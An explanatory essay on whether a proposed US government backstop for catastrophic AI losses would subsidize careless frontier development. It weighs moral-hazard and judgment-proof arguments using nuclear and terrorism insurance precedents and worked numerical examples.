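# Would a government backstop for AI losses subsidize reckless frontier development?

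## What a backstop for AI losses would be, and who has proposed one

A government backstop is a promise, made before any disaster, to pay losses above a stated amount with public money. The United States has had roughly similar arrangements for nuclear accidents since 1957 and for terrorist attacks since 2002. Since 2024, a small group of researchers, insurers and policy analysts has proposed one for AI. It would mainly concern companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Proponents have in mind disasters such as a cyberattack that takes down critical infrastructure, a pathogen designed with a model's help, or a system that escapes its developer's control.

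The usual objection to a backstop is moral hazard, the tendency of a firm to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. Defenders usually reply that developers could not pay for the disasters it would cover anyway. A firm that owes more in damages than its assets can cover is judgment-proof, and further damages no longer deter it. The strength of both arguments depends a good deal on the backstop's design, especially on who pays first and what the government charges for the coverage.

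Little private insurance exists for losses on this scale. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for model errors with limits of up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times in October 2026. In the same report, insurers that specialize in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars, if not hundreds. Those insurers sell the cover they describe as scarce, so their estimate deserves some skepticism. But Anthropic makes a similar point in the registration statement for its planned share offering, writing that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

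### How a loss passes through the layers

Insurers cut a large risk into layers and stack them in what they call a coverage tower. Each layer has a starting point and a width. If the total loss is L, a layer that starts at A and has width W pays

min(max(L − A, 0), W)

which is to say nothing until the loss reaches A, and then every further dollar until the layer has paid out W.

Suppose a developer's AI agents disable payment systems across the country and cause $100 billion in damage. The developer pays the first $500 million, and its private insurers cover the next $1.5 billion. A common pool run by five developers covers the next $23 billion, and the government has promised to pay the remaining $75 billion.

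| Layer | Covers losses | Pays in a $10 billion disaster | Pays in a $100 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own share | up to $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Private insurance | $0.5 to $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $2 to $25 billion | $8 billion | $23 billion |
| Government | above $25 billion | nothing | $75 billion |

If the five developers split the pool's bill equally, each owes $4.6 billion in the larger disaster. The developer that caused it therefore pays $5.1 billion, about a twentieth of the damage, leaving aside premiums and lost business. If the damage doubled to $200 billion, the government's bill would rise to $175 billion and the developer's would stay at $5.1 billion, provided the government never asked for its money back. The government would have taken over the developer's tail exposure, the part of its possible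 losses that comes from rare, very large disasters.

Developers could pay into the pool beforehand or pay assessments after an accident, as reactor owners do. They could also form a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes one for frontier developers. He argues that a mutual would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents because the companies' own money would be at risk.

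### Caps, indemnities, reinsurance and data-center finance

People use "backstop" for several different arrangements. A liability cap is a legal limit on what a developer must pay for one disaster, but it does not determine who pays the rest. In the invented case, if there were a $25 billion cap and no government money, the victims would bear the other $75 billion themselves.

Under an indemnity, the government pays the damages that the developer owes. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers, in which the government pays part of the claims on the policies they have sold. A developer whose insurer is reinsured still owes any damages above its policy limit, and it benefits only if insurers respond by selling larger or cheaper policies.

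A backstop can be an indemnity or reinsurance, with or without a cap on the developer's liability. The cap matters because without it, the government could promptly pay victims their $75 billion and then sue the developer to recover the money, leaving the developer about as exposed as before.

Public financing for data centers is a separate subject. A federal loan guarantee protects lenders if an AI business earns too little to repay them, even if nobody outside the deal has been harmed. Such guarantees may encourage too much building, but only caps, indemnities and reinsurance affect who compensates the victims of a disaster.

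### Two American models

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear reactors, and nearly every AI proposal borrows from it. Electric utilities had refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their possible losses, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recount. Under the Act as it now stands, a reactor's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country owes a share of the excess, up to a maximum per reactor. The two layers together come to about $16 billion. (Trout and colleagues give a lower figure for the industry pool, about $13 billion.)

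The Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's liability at the sum of two private layers of coverage. For losses above that sum, it commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but it names no amount. Reactor owners therefore have a firm cap, while victims of a very large accident have no guarantee of full compensation. Supporters of an AI backstop cite the act as a precedent and describe the government as its third layer, but a backstop that promised to pay all losses above a stated figure would go further than the act does.

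The terrorism program works through insurers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from their policies, and large construction projects stopped because bank loans often required that coverage. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 created what Sartain (2025), testifying to Congress for the insurance broker Marsh, called a federal reinsurance backstop. Naamane's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (2025), for the Government Accountability Office, explains that the Treasury shares some of the losses with private insurers after certifying that an event was an act of terrorism. Congress meant the program to be temporary but has renewed it four times, most recently to 2027. *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024), from Business Executives for National Security (BENS), reports that the renewals have increasingly limited the government's exposure, partly by raising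 the minimum industry loss that triggers federal payments.

Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has brought the government modest net revenue, but they call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has generated moral hazard. The terrorism model may also fit digital risks badly. In a comment on cyber insurance, the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) pointed out that the program was built to restore coverage that insurers had excluded. Cyber insurance has an active market, and its problem is accumulation risk, meaning that one failure can trigger claims on many policies at once. AI seems to have both problems, because insurers have begun to exclude it and, by Trout and colleagues' count, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments.

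### The AI proposals

In 2024 Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, presented two short papers at a workshop on generative AI and law. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) argued that frontier developers should bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Victims would not have to prove carelessness (strict liability) and could sue only the developer (exclusive liability). Developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap their liability well above what they could pay from their own assets.

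Trout argues for capping liability because premiums would otherwise become prohibitive, and because beyond some point more liability stops improving safety. He in effect distinguishes between the care level, how cautiously a firm does something, and the activity level, how much of it the firm does. In his view, a cap far above, say, $200 billion would reduce activity without raising care. He offers the $200 billion figure as an illustration, without data to support it.

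In his companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) addresses losses that no private insurer could carry. He proposes a compulsory federal indemnity program for anyone who trains a model above a certain amount of effective computing power. Developers would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their likelihood in a regular survey.

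The survey is the unusual part. A developer that pays the fee has an incentive to understate the danger, so Trout proposes paying respondents under a rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents also predict what the others will answer, and those whose answers turn out more common than predicted earn more. If respondents expect most others to be honest, they can expect to earn the most by being honest too. The agency could also ignore a developer's own estimate when it sets that developer's fee. Trout concedes that the mechanism needs more testing, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check the answers against.

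He prefers an indemnity to reinsurance because it lets the government act on developers' incentives without an insurer in between. But the indemnity's price has to track the risk. The old nuclear indemnity fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number. He observes that such a fee cannot have encouraged any precaution except choosing a lower output when the plant was designed.

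Stetler's *Reinsuring AI*, an April 2025 working paper, proposes three tiers: mandatory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool, and federally backed reinsurance for tail events. Unlike the pool in the invented case, his would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, which seems to leave less industry money to cover an extreme loss before the Treasury has to pay. *Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, an article in the Georgia State University Law Review, also starts from Price-Anderson, but its examples are medical risk tools and self-driving cars.

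By July 2026 Trout had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance, and was lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Its 37 authors include people from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, the RAND Corporation, OpenAI and Anthropic. The report states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer.

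Most of the report covers ordinary insurance for AI agents. Only the last part, which Trout and colleagues present as preliminary, covers catastrophes. It discusses four instruments: a government backstop, a developers' mutual, special liability rules, and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their principal if a defined disaster happens. Trout and colleagues estimate that private markets could cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. They turn to the state for larger losses, in part because it already bears some of the risk. No government can credibly promise not to help after a disaster, so firms may count on a rescue even though nobody has promised one, a problem economists also call charity hazard. Promising support in advance would at least let the government require security measures, transparency or premiums in return.

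*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which Gregory Allen wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS in September 2026, recommends that Congress prepare a backstop modeled on Price-Anderson and introduce it in stages. It says an incident database should come first, because Congress needs loss data to set the terms. CSIS credits the July report with a rough proposal for about $500 million in private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, which is close to the invented case above. CSIS puts more weight on the order of the layers than on the amounts, and says federal money should sit above industry capital and never replace it.

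CSIS also wants the statute to specify which model failures count, how large the combined loss must be, and who certifies the event. As a warning, it cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers spent years in court over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, with roughly $1.4 billion at stake. Its claim that a backstop that never pays out would cost nothing is less convincing. Fire insurance is valuable to homeowners even if their houses never burn down, and a free federal backstop would be valuable to a developer in the same way.

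Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes only that the federal government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. That would produce some of the numbers needed for a backstop without committing public money.

The people and organizations behind these documents overlap. Trout wrote both of the 2024 papers and led the July report, whose other authors include Dattani, also of AIUC, and someone from Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS paper. The CSIS paper relies on that report. Some of these people would also do business in the market that a backstop might create. None of this makes the idea wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement among independent authors would be.

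The calls reported in the press in October 2026 are much vaguer. The Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times says only that some industry officials want the US government to provide a liability backstop. It doesn't name the officials or report any threshold, price or conditions.

### Bills and official positions

As of mid-October 2026, there was no known bill to create an AI backstop and no known official endorsement of one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, instead want to hold developers financially responsible under existing liability law, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. She adds that legal experts doubt whether existing law is strong enough to do that.

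Proposals in Congress concern lawsuits and safety duties. Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Senate negotiators have been discussing a duty of care and government audits (Business Standard 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*), though President Trump has suggested he would not sign new AI rules. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its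 own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

The press accounts of these plans mention no backstop. A law like Trahan's could still create demand for one, because the lack of insurance matters more when developers are easier to sue.

### Money and care

Asking whether a backstop would subsidize reckless development means asking both whether it would transfer money to developers and whether it would make them less careful. It could do one without the other.

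In the earlier example, the government covers a $75 billion layer of losses. If the developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing the disaster, the government pays an average of $75 million a year. If the developer has $30 billion left after paying its share of the lower layers, then without a backstop the victims could collect that $30 billion but not the other $45 billion. A free backstop with a cap that shields the developer's remaining assets is therefore worth about $30 million a year to the developer and $45 million a year to its potential victims. The $30 million is an implicit subsidy, the yearly value to a firm of protection for which it does not pay the full price.

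If the government charged every insured firm the same flat premium of $30 million, this developer would no longer receive a subsidy, but it would still lose part of its reason to be careful. Without the backstop, halving the risk would cut its own expected loss by $15 million a year. With the flat premium, halving the risk would save it nothing in this layer. A risk-based premium, which rises and falls with the risk each firm creates, could strengthen the incentive instead. If that premium started at the full $75 million, halving the risk would save the developer $37.5 million, more than it would save with no backstop. A risk-based premium would also make each risky project more expensive, whereas a free backstop makes it cheaper and might lead to more such projects at the same level of care. These calculations assume that someone can measure the risk, which nobody can yet do with much confidence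 for frontier AI, and that developers respond to sums of this size.

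## The case that a backstop pays developers to take risks

Critics of a backstop start from the model that economists normally use for accidents, which the legal economist Steven Shavell did much to develop in the 1980s. A firm's work may harm strangers. The firm can lower the risk by spending money on precautions, and it pays damages if an accident happens anyway. If it wants to keep its total costs down, it will buy a precaution when

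c < (p − q) × L

where c is the precaution's yearly cost, p is the yearly chance of an accident without it, q is the chance with it, and L is what the firm would have to pay. When L equals the whole harm, the firm buys exactly those precautions that are worth their cost to society. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, puts the same idea in words: firms that are strictly liable invest in precaution until the marginal cost equals the marginal benefit. A liability cap lowers L but leaves the harm as large as before.

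### A $300 million precaution

Suppose a developer has $400 billion in assets and no debts. Each year there is a 1% chance that its models cause a $100 billion disaster. It could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $300 million a year to better contain its most capable agents. Under full liability, this precaution saves it $500 million a year in expected damages, so it spends the money. If the law caps its liability at $20 billion, the same precaution saves it only $100 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend the $300 million.

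| Developer's yearly cost, including expected damages | With the precaution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $800 million | $1,000 million |
| $20 billion cap | $400 million | $200 million |

The cap therefore saves the developer, which now pays $200 million a year instead of $800 million, $600 million a year. But the taxpayers or victims who bear the losses above $20 billion take on an expected $800 million a year. That is $200 million more than the developer saves, because nobody buys a precaution worth $200 million more than it costs.

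In this example, any cap below $60 billion would stop the developer from buying the precaution. With a higher cap, the developer would still buy it but might skip more expensive ones. The developer could pay for the disaster four times over, so the usual defense of a backstop, that developers are judgment-proof, doesn't apply here.

### More projects, and cheaper money for them

A cap also affects how much risky work a developer takes on. Suppose the work in the example earns $500 million a year before accident costs. Under full liability, those costs would be at least $800 million, so the developer would drop the project. Under the cap, they would be $200 million, so the developer would go ahead even though the expected harm is $1 billion a year.

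A regulator could order the developer to buy the precaution. The developer's costs would then be $400 million, and it would still go ahead with a project whose safety spending and expected harm total $800 million. Safety rules can correct how much care developers take without correcting how much development they undertake, unless the regulator is willing to forbid some projects.

This calculation treats the developer's earnings as the whole benefit of the project. If customers gained another $1 billion a year that the developer couldn't charge for, the project would be worth doing, and full liability would block it. Weil argues that the danger to innovation is overstated because, if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, investors will still have strong reasons to fund it after developers pay for the harm they cause. That seems right for AI as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether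 a project close to breaking even would be funded.

The effect on activity also depends on the kind of liability. Weil points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or a smaller car would have been enough. He expects them to ask similarly narrow questions of AI developers under ordinary negligence law, which requires only reasonable care. A developer that followed accepted safety practices might owe nothing, even if it should never have built the system. Only strict liability would make it count the full expected harm when deciding whether to build the system.

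These savings also raise the developer's market value. If investors value each dollar of steady yearly profit at ten dollars, an extra $600 million a year adds $6 billion, and the developer can then raise more money for each share it sells.

A backstop also protects a developer's lenders. In an American bankruptcy, people with damage claims normally rank alongside lenders who hold no collateral. Suppose a developer with $400 billion in assets owes such lenders $320 billion when it causes a $100 billion disaster. Claims total $420 billion, so everyone collects about 95 cents on the dollar and the lenders lose about $15 billion. If the backstop caps the developer's liability at $20 billion, claims total only $340 billion and the lenders lose nothing. They can therefore charge less interest, and they have less reason to ask about safety before they lend. Economists make much the same argument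 about banks whose debts the government guarantees.

The discount would be tiny for this disaster. If the disaster had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, lenders would expect to lose about $76 million a year on $320 billion of debt. But the discount would grow quickly for larger disasters. Without a cap, lenders would lose more than a third of their money if the damage were $300 billion.

Supporters of a liability cap often say its purpose is to make investment easier. When Congress was considering whether to renew the Price-Anderson Act, Vice President Dick Cheney said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants without it. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2002) that this might be true but didn't justify renewal. He argued that a government shouldn't subsidize an activity merely because nobody would do it otherwise. Someone also has to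 show that the activity is worth its full cost, and explain why private investors can't see that or can't earn enough from it.

### The least careful firm in a race

Suppose two developers sell similar models, and only one of them buys the $300 million precaution. As the table shows, the careful developer's annual costs are $200 million lower than its rival's under full liability but $200 million higher under the cap. With the cap in place, the careless developer can use its savings to cut prices or buy more computing power, while the careful one has to cover the difference or drop the precaution. If the precaution also delays each release by a few months, the careless developer reaches customers first.

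Sharing losses across the industry can make this worse. In the five-developer pool described earlier, the developer that causes a $100 billion disaster pays $5.1 billion, and each of the other four pays $4.6 billion, however careful it was. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* similarly argues that Price-Anderson, by pooling reactor operators' risks, gives no operator a reason to consider the financial cost of hazards specific to its own plant or site. Supporters of a mutual would answer that members who share losses have a reason to police each other.

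The argument about a race is an inference from the accident model, and the nuclear industry is a poor test of it because utilities with regional monopolies weren't racing each other. If being first is worth tens of billions of dollars, a difference of $200 million a year probably won't decide how carefully developers work. Full liability would then be too weak to slow the race, and a cap would weaken that restraint further.

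### What the nuclear critics could show

Heyes has little doubt that an operator facing more liability will work harder to prevent a catastrophe, but he is equally clear that there is almost no hard evidence on the safety of actual plants. He quotes the economist Ralph Winter, who testified in a Canadian court case over a similar cap that accidents must be more likely when operators pay only a few cents on the dollar. Asked how much more likely, Winter said nobody could give a precise estimate. But he pointed to a memo from the utility Ontario Hydro, which he read as showing that the utility had discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for alternatives to spending more.

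Heyes himself raises two complications. One is that damage to its own plant and reputation would make a major accident very expensive for an operator even with a cap. In the AI example, if the disaster also cost the developer $50 billion in lost business, the precaution would save it $350 million a year under the cap, and it would buy the precaution after all. The developer would break even with $40 billion in losses of its own, a tenth of its assets, which is a plausible loss for a company that has just caused a $100 billion disaster.

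Critics can reply that the cap would still lead the developer to reject other precautions. Counting its own losses, the developer would pay up to $750 million a year for the same reduction in risk under full liability, but only up to $350 million under the cap. The $400 million gap is the same as it was without those losses. Whether it matters in practice depends on how many useful precautions cost between $350 million and $750 million a year, which nobody seems to know.

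Regulation also complicates the argument, because inspectors may prevent an operator from cutting corners even if it wants to. Heyes thinks Price-Anderson shifts the burden of safety onto the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he describes himself as a skeptic about regulators. The objection to a backstop is stronger for AI, since frontier developers face nothing like the commission's licensing and inspection.

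The government could try to solve the problem by charging each firm a premium that tracks its risk. In a 2005 exchange on Econlib, the economist Lynne Kiesling doubted that a central authority under political pressure would assess risks better than private parties with their own money at stake. She wanted reinsurers to take on nuclear risk instead. Arnold Kling replied that those reinsurers would have to predict what juries would award, which might have little to do with the harm a plant had caused. He trusted markets more than regulators, and regulators more than juries in class actions. If he is right about juries, the full-liability row in the table is too favorable, because developers facing inflated awards would overspend on some precautions and abandon some projects worth doing.

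There is also a respectable argument for subsidizing an industry whose benefits mostly go to other people. Heyes accepts that one market failure can sometimes offset another, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever claims such an exception. If the government does want to help, he would rather it give the industry cash and leave the safety incentives alone. In the AI example, a fixed payment of $600 million a year would leave the developer exactly as well off as the cap does. The developer would still face full liability, so it would buy the precaution, and the public would pay $600 million a year rather than an expected $800 million. Heyes wonders how voters would feel about such a visible payment.

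### Why an unused guarantee still has value

Heyes argues that Price-Anderson can be a subsidy even if the government never pays a claim. If the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he writes, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. Defenders of the act often say it has cost the government nothing. Benjamin Zycher argued in a 1992 letter to *Regulation* that it would confer an actual subsidy only if an accident exceeded its limit, and none ever had. Heyes calls Zycher's argument fuzzy thinking. The CSIS paper makes the same claim as Zycher about an AI backstop that never pays out.

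A guarantee changes decisions before anyone makes a claim. This year, the developer in the example skips the precaution and its lenders set their interest rate. In finance theory, this protection is a put option, which is valuable even before its holder uses it. With a 1% chance of disaster each year, the developer has about a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without one. If it does, the cap will have saved it $27 billion over those years, and the government's accounts will show no payments.

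A long record without accidents helps show how large the subsidy is, but frontier AI has no comparable record. If the yearly chance of disaster were 5%, the chance of going 45 years without one would be only about one in ten, so a 45-year clean record is some evidence that the risk is lower than that.

The nuclear industry also replied that its customers already paid for the coverage through their electricity bills. That is true of the insurance reactor owners buy, but the dispute is over damage above the cap, for which they buy none. According to Heyes, the Department of Energy concluded in 1992 that the limits subsidize the industry to the extent that they reduce its insurance premiums. He adds that the industry's lobbyists must think the subsidy is large, or they wouldn't spend so much to keep it. But they might also have been spending to avoid years of uncertainty over lawsuits.

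### The opponents of AI liability shields

Critics of AI liability limits in 2025 and 2026 have mostly argued against something stronger than a backstop. The clearest example is an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that OpenAI supported in April 2026. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would limit liability for events such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and show that it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Tolomia (2026) also describes the bill's condition about intent and recklessness in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*.

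If such a shield removed liability completely, the developer in the example could owe nothing for its $100 billion disaster. The $300 million precaution would then save it nothing in damages, unless a court considered skipping the precaution reckless. A backstop that starts at $25 billion would at least leave the developer and its industry with the losses below that.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told senators that giving AI companies immunity similar to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, would repeat that law's mistake on a far larger scale. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, the group's president, Carson (2026), told the Senate Commerce Committee that when Congress passed Section 230, 7% of Americans had internet access and Facebook was eight years away. He said that courts never got the chance to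 work out rules for actual harms, and that repealing the protection became nearly impossible once the industry had grown.

Carson was arguing against a federal law that would block state AI rules without replacing them. A Senate Commerce Committee document on an earlier proposal of that kind warned that victims of even catastrophic physical harm would have no recourse against developers. A paid backstop would be very different. Carson himself favors mandatory liability insurance matched to a system's capability and risk, which most backstop proposals include as their first layer. But his point about permanence also applies to a backstop. Congress expected Price-Anderson to last ten years, and it is still in force almost seventy years later.

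Weil offers the most developed case that liability makes AI developers careful. A company's users can leave if its product harms them, but strangers can't, so without liability the company has too little reason to protect strangers. He also argues that liability works without anyone having to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. This is convincing for frequent harms, since developers learn something about their risks from each lawsuit.

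The argument is less convincing for rare disasters, where a developer has to act on its own estimate of the risk before any lawsuit. If the developer in the example believed that the precaution would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would expect to save only $50 million and would refuse to buy the precaution with or without the cap on its liability.

The argument has powerful supporters in Washington, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told a House committee in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity...*, quoted him calling a liability shield "good business for them, bad business for the American people." He found it absurd that labs would warn of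 a 10% chance of extinction and then ask the government to relieve them of liability.

Bessent somewhat exaggerates what the labs have requested. In an essay before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, according to FedScoop. That is much less than an exemption for disasters. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill fits Bessent's description better.

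Senator Josh Hawley has made a similar argument. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he predicted that developers would give more attention to training their agents if they knew they would be liable for them. His planned bill would make companies liable when they design agents recklessly. That falls short of full liability in the accident model, because a developer could skip many worthwhile precautions without being reckless.

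According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, some people in industry and government oppose a liability shield because they believe exposure to liability compels developers to manage their risks.

Some commentators suspect that AI companies' warnings are a bid for government protection. On the right, RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI systems are so deeply built into banking, health care and defense that their makers become too big to fail. On the left, The National Memo's *The Big Whine* presumes that AI executives want the government to protect them from disasters that would bankrupt them, and asks why they don't just shut the systems down. Both articles guess at motives, but RedState's scenario does raise the possibility that developers would count on a rescue.

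These critics all assume that developers would otherwise face substantial liability, which is uncertain. Eastland reports that courts have few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm or on how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told her that it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share the responsibility. If courts mostly blame users, a cap on developers' liability would remove less liability than the critics fear.

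The administration has also changed its position. In October 2026, its AI task force warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and fix security incidents. A month later, the task force urged federal agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic-language account of Bloomberg's reporting. Officials feared that the threat of enforcement was discouraging companies from sharing important information. A developer that expects to pay for an incident has a reason to keep quiet about it as well as a reason to prevent it. The simple accident model leaves out this problem because it assumes that everyone learns about an accident and who caused it.

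## The case that leaving victims unpaid is worse

The developer in the critics' example could pay in full for its $100 billion disaster, but defenders of a backstop worry more about developers that couldn't. If a disaster costs more than the developer's assets are worth, bankruptcy limits what it pays, whether or not Congress caps its liability, and victims are not compensated for the rest.

The theory behind this argument is also Steven Shavell's. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He can't lose more than $30,000, so he takes only as much care as a $30,000 accident would justify. In the earlier formula, a firm with assets A buys a precaution only when

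c < (p − q) × min(L, A)

The same limit affects how much risky work a firm takes on. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on making it safe.

### A developer with $20 billion

Suppose the developer in the example has $20 billion instead of $400 billion. The $300 million precaution still cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so the precaution saves it just $100 million a year on average, and the developer doesn't buy it. A $20 billion liability cap changes nothing, because the developer had no more than that to lose. After a disaster, the victims collect $20 billion and go uncompensated for the other $80 billion.

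| Rule for a developer with $20 billion | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does it buy the precaution? | Victims collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $100 million | No | $20 billion |
| $20 billion cap | $100 million | No | $20 billion |
| $20 billion cap and free backstop | $100 million | No | $100 billion |
| $80 billion cap, with compulsory insurance at a risk-based price | $400 million | Yes | $80 billion |

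In the third row, victims receive $80 billion more with the backstop, and the developer is as careless as it would be without it. The moral hazard objection is weak here because the backstop doesn't remove any deterrent that was working.

Shavell adds that the problem is milder under ordinary negligence law, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts would consider skipping the precaution negligent, any developer with more than $30 billion would buy it, because skipping it would mean a 1% chance each year of losing everything. Under strict liability, the developer would need more than $60 billion, because the precaution would only make a judgment less likely. Trout wants strict liability for AI catastrophes, which makes it more important to address the gap between a developer's assets and the harm it can do.

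### A cap above what the developer owns

Trout addresses that gap with the arrangement in the table's last row. He grants that a cap might appear to create moral hazard, but points out that solvency usually limits liability anyway. With a high enough cap and compulsory insurance, developers would effectively be liable for more than they are now.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows why requiring people to carry liability insurance can lead them to reduce risk. A person with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected liability is $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of coverage, he pays a premium of about $5,000. Cutting the risk to 0.9% then saves him $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability if he were uninsured.

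Suppose the law sets the cap at $80 billion and requires the developer with $20 billion to insure all of it. An insurer that sets its premium at exactly the expected loss charges $800 million a year, or $400 million if the developer buys the precaution. The precaution costs $300 million, so the developer buys it and pays $700 million a year in total. If the work earns only $500 million a year before accident costs, as in the earlier example, the developer drops the project. Without the insurance requirement it would have gone ahead, because its expected liability was only $200 million a year.

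Trout also favors compulsory insurance because he expects the developers that most underestimate the risks to be the most successful, a form of the winner's curse. A developer that believes a disaster is nearly impossible won't respond to the threat of a lawsuit, but it would still have to pay a premium based on someone else's estimate.

A developer won't voluntarily buy an $80 billion policy, because three-quarters of the premium would go toward losses above $20 billion, which the developer would otherwise leave to its victims. The law therefore has to require it.

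The insurer must also be able to observe how careful the developer is. If it can't, and charges a flat $800 million, the precaution saves the developer nothing. The developer would refuse even an equally effective $50 million precaution that it would have bought without insurance. In Shavell's 1986 model, fully insured firms take no care when insurers can't observe it. He notes that insurers can verify the installation of a safety device fairly easily, but may find it hard to tell how well a utility trains its operators. An AI insurer could probably confirm that a developer had installed a containment system, but would have more trouble judging whether the staff took the system's warnings seriously.

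Shavell's later paper finds that if insurers can't observe how much care firms take, requiring a minimum level of assets may be better. This requirement keeps the poorest firms out of the activity without weakening the incentives of the others. In AI, it would favor the largest companies.

The argument for a high cap also depends on coverage that the private market probably can't supply today. Trout and colleagues think that private coverage for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030, but only if insurers work together. Even with a $30 billion policy, the developer would skip the precaution, because taking it would save only $150 million a year in premiums. Coverage would have to exceed $60 billion before the developer took the precaution, so the industry or the government would have to provide what private insurers can't and charge for it according to risk.

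Critics can accept all this and still reject the cap. In *Renewal of the Price Anderson Act* (2002), the former nuclear regulator Bradford told a Senate subcommittee that the industry's mutual insurance could continue without the limit on liability. In the AI example, the law could likewise require $80 billion of insurance without setting a cap. The developer's own $20 billion would then be at stake too, and the precaution would save the developer $500 million a year, the same amount a rich developer would save under full liability.

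Trout answers that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. But an insurer is liable only up to the policy limit, even if the developer owes more. A cap might still help by making lawsuits more predictable, or by persuading investors and developers to accept the insurance requirement. Those are weaker reasons than keeping premiums affordable.

### Developers richer than the cap

The $80 billion cap reduces what a developer with $400 billion stands to lose, so the most it would pay to halve the risk falls from $500 million a year to $400 million. It would still buy the $300 million precaution but would reject one that cost $450 million.

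Trout's guidelines conflict for a company this large. A cap well above its solvency would have to exceed $400 billion, yet he doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers any more careful. If Congress set one cap for the whole industry, it could make a startup more careful and a giant less so. Which effect is larger would depend on developers' balance sheets, including how much of a company's market value would survive a disaster.

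Weil proposes a remedy for judgment-proof developers that needs neither a cap nor insurance. As Trout describes it, courts would add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm correlated with a catastrophe too large to insure. Suppose the developer with $20 billion has a 10% chance each year of a minor accident that could easily have become the $100 billion disaster. Punitive damages of $8 billion per accident would cost it an expected $800 million a year, equal to the expected loss it escapes through bankruptcy. If the precaution halved both risks, it would save the developer $500 million a year.

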